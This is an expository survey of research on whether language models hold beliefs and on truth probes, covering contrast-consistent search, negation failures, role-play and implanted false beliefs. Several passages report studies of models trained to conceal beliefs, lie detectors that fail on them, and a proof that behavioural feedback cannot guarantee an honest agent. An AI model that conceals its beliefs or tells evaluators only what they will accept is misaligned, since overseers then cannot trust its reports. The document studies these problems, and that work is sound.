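Language models also handle false propositions that other people believe. A model playing Aristotle will deny that the earth orbits the sun, and a model reading about someone may need to keep track of that person's mistakes. *Mechanist* (2026) uses prompts in which James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, which is false. Some then ask where the final actually is, and others ask where James thinks it is. To answer both correctly, a model has to treat the false proposition as James's opinion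 and not as a fact.

### Probes for truth

Researchers train truth probes to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, whatever the statement is about. They train the supervised kind on statements they have labelled true or false. The simplest version subtracts the model's average activations for the false statements from its average for the true ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new statement by how far its activations lie along that direction. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes trained on one set of statements also worked well on others. They also found that moving a false statement's activations in the "true" direction made the model more likely to label it true.

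Supervised probes need people to supply the labels, so they may learn what people think is true. They are also hard to train for questions that nobody can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. They turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". From the activations for each text they subtract the average for all the texts with the same answer, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train a probe to give the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

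L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Neither term of the loss uses the right answer to the question. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

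The method sorts answers into two groups but does not determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to avoid this. They tested six models on ten sets of questions. When one model that had trained on most of these questions is excluded, the method's probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels.

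Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe might find what a model "knows" even when the model's answers are wrong.

### What else the probes can find

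Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the loss by detecting any feature that each question either has or lacks, even one unrelated to truth. For example, let h be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. If a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, then p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) is h − h, which is 0, and the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻ is also 0. The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value.

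The probabilities that a statement and its negation are true should add up to 1, and so should the probabilities that they are true on a supposition. If we suppose that Paris is in Japan, for example, then "Paris is in Asia" is true and "Paris is not in Asia" is false. Any coherent supposition is consistent in this way, though Burns and colleagues thought that few features of a model's activations other than truth would be.

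The proof shows that such probes are possible but not that training produces them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested several cases. In one, the prompts asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. On the language model Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy about the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

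In another test, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's real sentiment badly. But the prompt also stated that everyone always copied Alice's answers, and it ended with a speaker giving an opinion, so a model that predicts text should predict that the speaker will agree with her. A plot of the activations showed that the model still represented whether the review was positive, but less prominently. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the probe than against the idea that the model has a view of the review. In a third test, the prompt described Alice's outlook only in general terms, and almost half the contrast-consistent probes still picked up her opinion on the topic that the outlook concerned.

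These tests used models from 2022 or earlier, but Farquhar and colleagues' proof applies to any model. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) presents a method for keeping prominent but irrelevant features from misleading the probe, but researchers still need more than consistency under negation to find beliefs.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found a different problem in 2023, which also affected supervised probes. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, probes that had learned to identify true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. This would happen if a probe ignored the word "not", since a probe that was right about 90% of the original statements would then be right about only 10% of their negations. But Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on negated statements, and even these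 did not generalise well.

In 2024 Lennart Bürger and his colleagues suggested how this could happen although the model represents truth. They describe the activations for a statement as roughly

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for statements of that kind, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G represents truth in general, while t_P reverses under negation. Among affirmative statements, the direction from false to true is t_G + t_P. Among negated statements it is t_G − t_P. If a probe learns the first direction and researchers apply it to negated statements, the gap between true and false is proportional to

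(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, false negations score higher than true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements and keeping only t_G fixes this.

*Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect language models, fitted such a probe to Qwen3-32B. Its training data were statements about cities, translations from Spanish, and the negations of both. The probe separated true from false perfectly among affirmative statements and among negated ones. The same direction worked on other statements in 15 models. In the median model, a true statement scored higher than a false one 96% of the time, but with a threshold that rejected 99% of false statements, the probe accepted only half the true ones.

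### Truth according to the text

A probe that handles negation may still detect what is true according to the text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how truth probes respond to earlier sentences. One set of prompts asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" appear before the answer, and the prompt labels them correct or incorrect. Labeling the premises incorrect should remove support from the answer "December" if the model accepts these labels, but should make no difference if it relies on its own judgment of the premises.

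One probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave right answers an average probability of 0.92 when the prompt labeled the premises correct and 0.60 when it labeled them incorrect. With no premises, the average was 0.50 over right and wrong answers together. So the probe's output depended largely on how the prompt labeled the premises, even though they were general knowledge that the model had probably learned.

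The same kind of probe behaved differently on descriptions of pictures. It should have given "The children are wet" a high probability when the prompt called the description "Four children are playing in some water" correct, and a much lower one when the prompt called it incorrect. But the average probability for statements that followed from their descriptions fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. The model had no access to the pictures, so it could hardly have been relying on its own beliefs about them. It seems more likely that the probe responded to the content of the description and gave too little weight to the word "incorrect".

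Irrelevant text also changed the probes' output. For several probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or random characters changed it about as much as the relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved the effect of irrelevant text. Still, the direction does affect the model's processing. When Schouten and colleagues moved the activations for a premise towards "false" in a larger Llama 2 model, the probability of a conclusion that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points.

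These prompts label premises as correct or incorrect and don't ask the model to suppose them. But the results suggest that a truth probe could also give a high score to "Paris is in Asia" after a prompt that supposes Paris is in Japan. Researchers could test this by putting the same sentence after "It is a fact that", after "Suppose that" and after a line introducing a story. If the probe gives a high score in all three cases, it detects what the text presents as true at that point.

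Recent studies label fictional statements differently. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) includes true and false claims about fiction, such as "Peter Pan can fly", as well as claims about the real world, definitions and logic. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats fictional statements as neither true nor false, because they are about things that don't exist. Both choices are defensible, but probes trained on the two sets of labels would detect different things. A model with no false beliefs could represent both that Peter Pan flies in the story and that he doesn't exist.

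The choice of contexts can also make the labels ambiguous. Suppose researchers collect activations only from prompts that tell the model to give the false answer, and the model always does so. Then "true" and "not the answer the prompt asked for" apply to the same statements, so a probe trained on these activations is as ambiguous as one trained only on truthful stories about the key. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that fail for this kind of reason, even though a linear probe could still recover the truth from the model's activations.

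### Playing a part and holding an implanted belief

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared models' activations with how firmly the models held to false claims. They had models play 15 characters from the past, some of them real, such as Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light waves, and others on the same topics, also false, that the character would have rejected.

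One test scored statements on a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1. A second placed a false claim in the model's own earlier output and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A third used questions whose answers depended on the claim to check whether the model would reason from it.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of further training. The first used 300 answers written in character. The second, a longer process, used a written description of the character's outlook and then the character's descriptions of itself. The third used bad advice, such as bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

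| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defends false claims | Reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28, for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities | 56% | 82% |

The first model looks much like someone who supposes the character's beliefs to perform a part. It makes the claims fluently but gives up most of them when challenged. It defended 65% of the true statements that its character would have accepted, so it does not give way to every challenge. The other two models held on to false claims much more often. But an actor who stays in character will also defend the character's opinions, so a high rate of defence does not by itself show belief.

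The probe scores are also uncertain evidence. In the models trained on in-character answers, false claims that the characters would have believed scored 0.43 on average, but the training accounts for only 0.05 of this. These claims must have scored fairly high before any role-play, perhaps because they sound plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Still, the scores were related to behaviour. The models trained on in-character answers defended about 27% of claims scoring one standard deviation above the average, and about 7% of those scoring one standard deviation below it.

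In other recent tests, role-play caused probes to make errors. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing people whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight probes from earlier work, and many failed, especially at telling right from wrong answers given by the same character. This comparison matters because a probe can succeed just by detecting role-play if characters give all the wrong answers and none of the right ones.

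Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold beliefs that they then concealed, and verified the beliefs using the models' written reasoning. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. A judge that read the reasoning reached 82% accuracy, counting true and false statements equally, but partly because the same kind of reasoning had been used to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

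Researchers can also try to give a model a new belief. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared putting a false claim in the prompt with training the model on documents that treat the claim as true. On statements taken from multiple-choice questions, truth probes tended to classify the false claim as true after either treatment. The researchers then told the models that they had been trained on false facts and encouraged them to scrutinise their beliefs. This lowered the probe scores more for claims in the prompt than for claims implanted by training.

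This is roughly what we would expect if the first were more like suppositions and the second more like beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude more broadly that implanted beliefs can behave much like genuine knowledge but remain fragile if they contradict basic facts about the world. The probe results are less reliable for statements phrased as conversation, where probes also gave false claims high scores in the original, untrained model.

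### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards in 2024 for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief, which Millière and Buckner summarise:

- Accuracy: the states should track the truth.
- Coherence: they should be consistent with one another, in logic and in meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading them should work for different subjects.
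- Use: the model should rely on them to produce its output.

A supposition can meet the last three conditions. The model that answers "yen" uses the supposition that Paris is in Japan. If it also answers that Paris is in Asia and not in Europe, what it represents is coherent. And a method that reads suppositions about cities might work just as well for suppositions about medicine or football.

Accuracy is a standard for a whole class of states, since one false belief does not stop a person from being a believer. It seems to exclude suppositions, because people often suppose things they know to be false. But most ordinary text contains few suppositions, so a probe that detects "true according to the text" will be accurate on most tests. And when a probe finds a particular false proposition, accuracy does not reveal whether the model believes it by mistake or merely supposes it, since Ann's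 belief that the bridge is closed may be as false as Ben's supposition.

Applying the standards across contexts would better separate belief from supposition. A belief about where Paris is should guide the model's answers whenever they depend on Paris's location, and it should cohere with everything else the model believes. A supposition needs to do this only while it lasts. Someone who supposes that Paris is in Japan has to set aside many beliefs, such as that the train from London to Paris runs under the Channel, and takes them up again afterwards. A researcher could end the supposition in the prompt and then test whether the pattern still affects the model's answers. She could also give the model evidence that Paris is in France, which should make it give up a belief that Paris is in Japan but is no reason to stop supposing it.

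In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world, and note that philosophers have not agreed on a theory of knowledge. Such a model consists of variables, arrows showing which variables influence which, and probabilities for their values. Their example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind.

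This choice suggests a simple way to represent supposition. If Ben's beliefs are a causal model, he can set the variable for the bridge to "closed", compute how long his journey would take, and then restore the old value. He can treat the closure as something that just happens, or as evidence about its causes, such as a flood that would also close the next bridge. Either way, his beliefs stay the same. But a neural network may not contain a causal model that researchers can separate from the computations it performs, so they can't use this representation to work out where in the network to look for a supposition.

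Friedl and colleagues use it to prove that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. An agent that reports its own beliefs and one that predicts what its evaluators would accept may give the same answers throughout training. The second agent treats the evaluators' opinion the way the probes treated Alice's.

### Whether language models have beliefs at all

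Some sceptics think that language models have no beliefs, and that talk of their beliefs is a category mistake or at best a useful fiction. One argument is that a model learning to predict the next word is scored the same way whether the text is true or false, so it may represent what people are likely to write without believing any of it.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that there is a serious argument against attributing beliefs to such models, but points out that most people use models with further training, which adjusts them to produce answers that people rate highly. Other models also process images, which may connect their states to the world more directly. The point about training is weaker than it looks, because raters reward what they think is true and, as Burns and colleagues note, can't always detect errors. Still, children have beliefs even though they also learn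 from people who make mistakes.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the question in two. They first argue that language models represent the world, because their internal states meet the conditions that leading theories set for representation. For example, the states carry information about the world and affect what the model does, and training selects them for this. They also reject the objections that a system that learns only from text can't understand what the text is about, that a system trained to predict words does nothing else, and that memorised answers and shortcuts explain the models' success.

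But they think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they have plans and goals but doesn't prove it. The requirement is especially important for telling belief from supposition, because Ben's supposition represents the world too. Evidence that a model represents the bridge as closed therefore doesn't settle whether the model believes this or only supposes it. Millière and Buckner mention a related worry, that models' answers vary with the wording of a question. If a model treats the bridge as closed only when the question is worded a certain way, that looks more like a supposition prompted by the wording than a belief.

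Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that language models have beliefs, without examining the models' activations. As Millière and Buckner report, they start from the everyday observation that language models answer questions. Answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in thinking that models answer questions, we are justified in thinking that they have beliefs. A sceptic can reply that an actor playing Aristotle also answers questions on stage, and although the actor has beliefs, we can't infer them from Aristotle's lines. So even if the argument shows that a model believes something, it does not show that the model believes what it has just asserted.

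Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street doubt that anyone can yet measure how strongly a model believes something. If researchers ask the model for its confidence, the answer depends partly on the random choice of words. If they repeat a question and count the answers, the count depends on settings that the user controls. They can also read the probability of the next word, but the probability that a model will write "Paris" is not its degree of belief that Paris is the capital of France. These objections to the methods leave open whether models have degrees of belief.

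The case for belief is stronger for language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and the ability to make plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss agents in a simulated town called Smallville that store their observations as sentences. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do, and used their replies in its plans.

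Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply Stalnaker's account of belief, which says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. They suggest that an AI agent with sentences stored in its memory believes what those sentences state, because they guide its plans and actions. Some philosophers hold that belief also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences, and they would call such agents borderline believers at most.

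Stalnaker's account distinguishes Ben from Ann, since only Ann is disposed to take the detour. It also implies that an agent could turn a supposition into a belief by accident. For example, a user might ask a delivery agent how long its route would take if the bridge were closed, and the program might store the sentence "The bridge is closed" without the "if". The next morning the agent reads its memory and sends every lorry by the motorway. On Stalnaker's account it now believes that the bridge is closed, although nobody has told it so.
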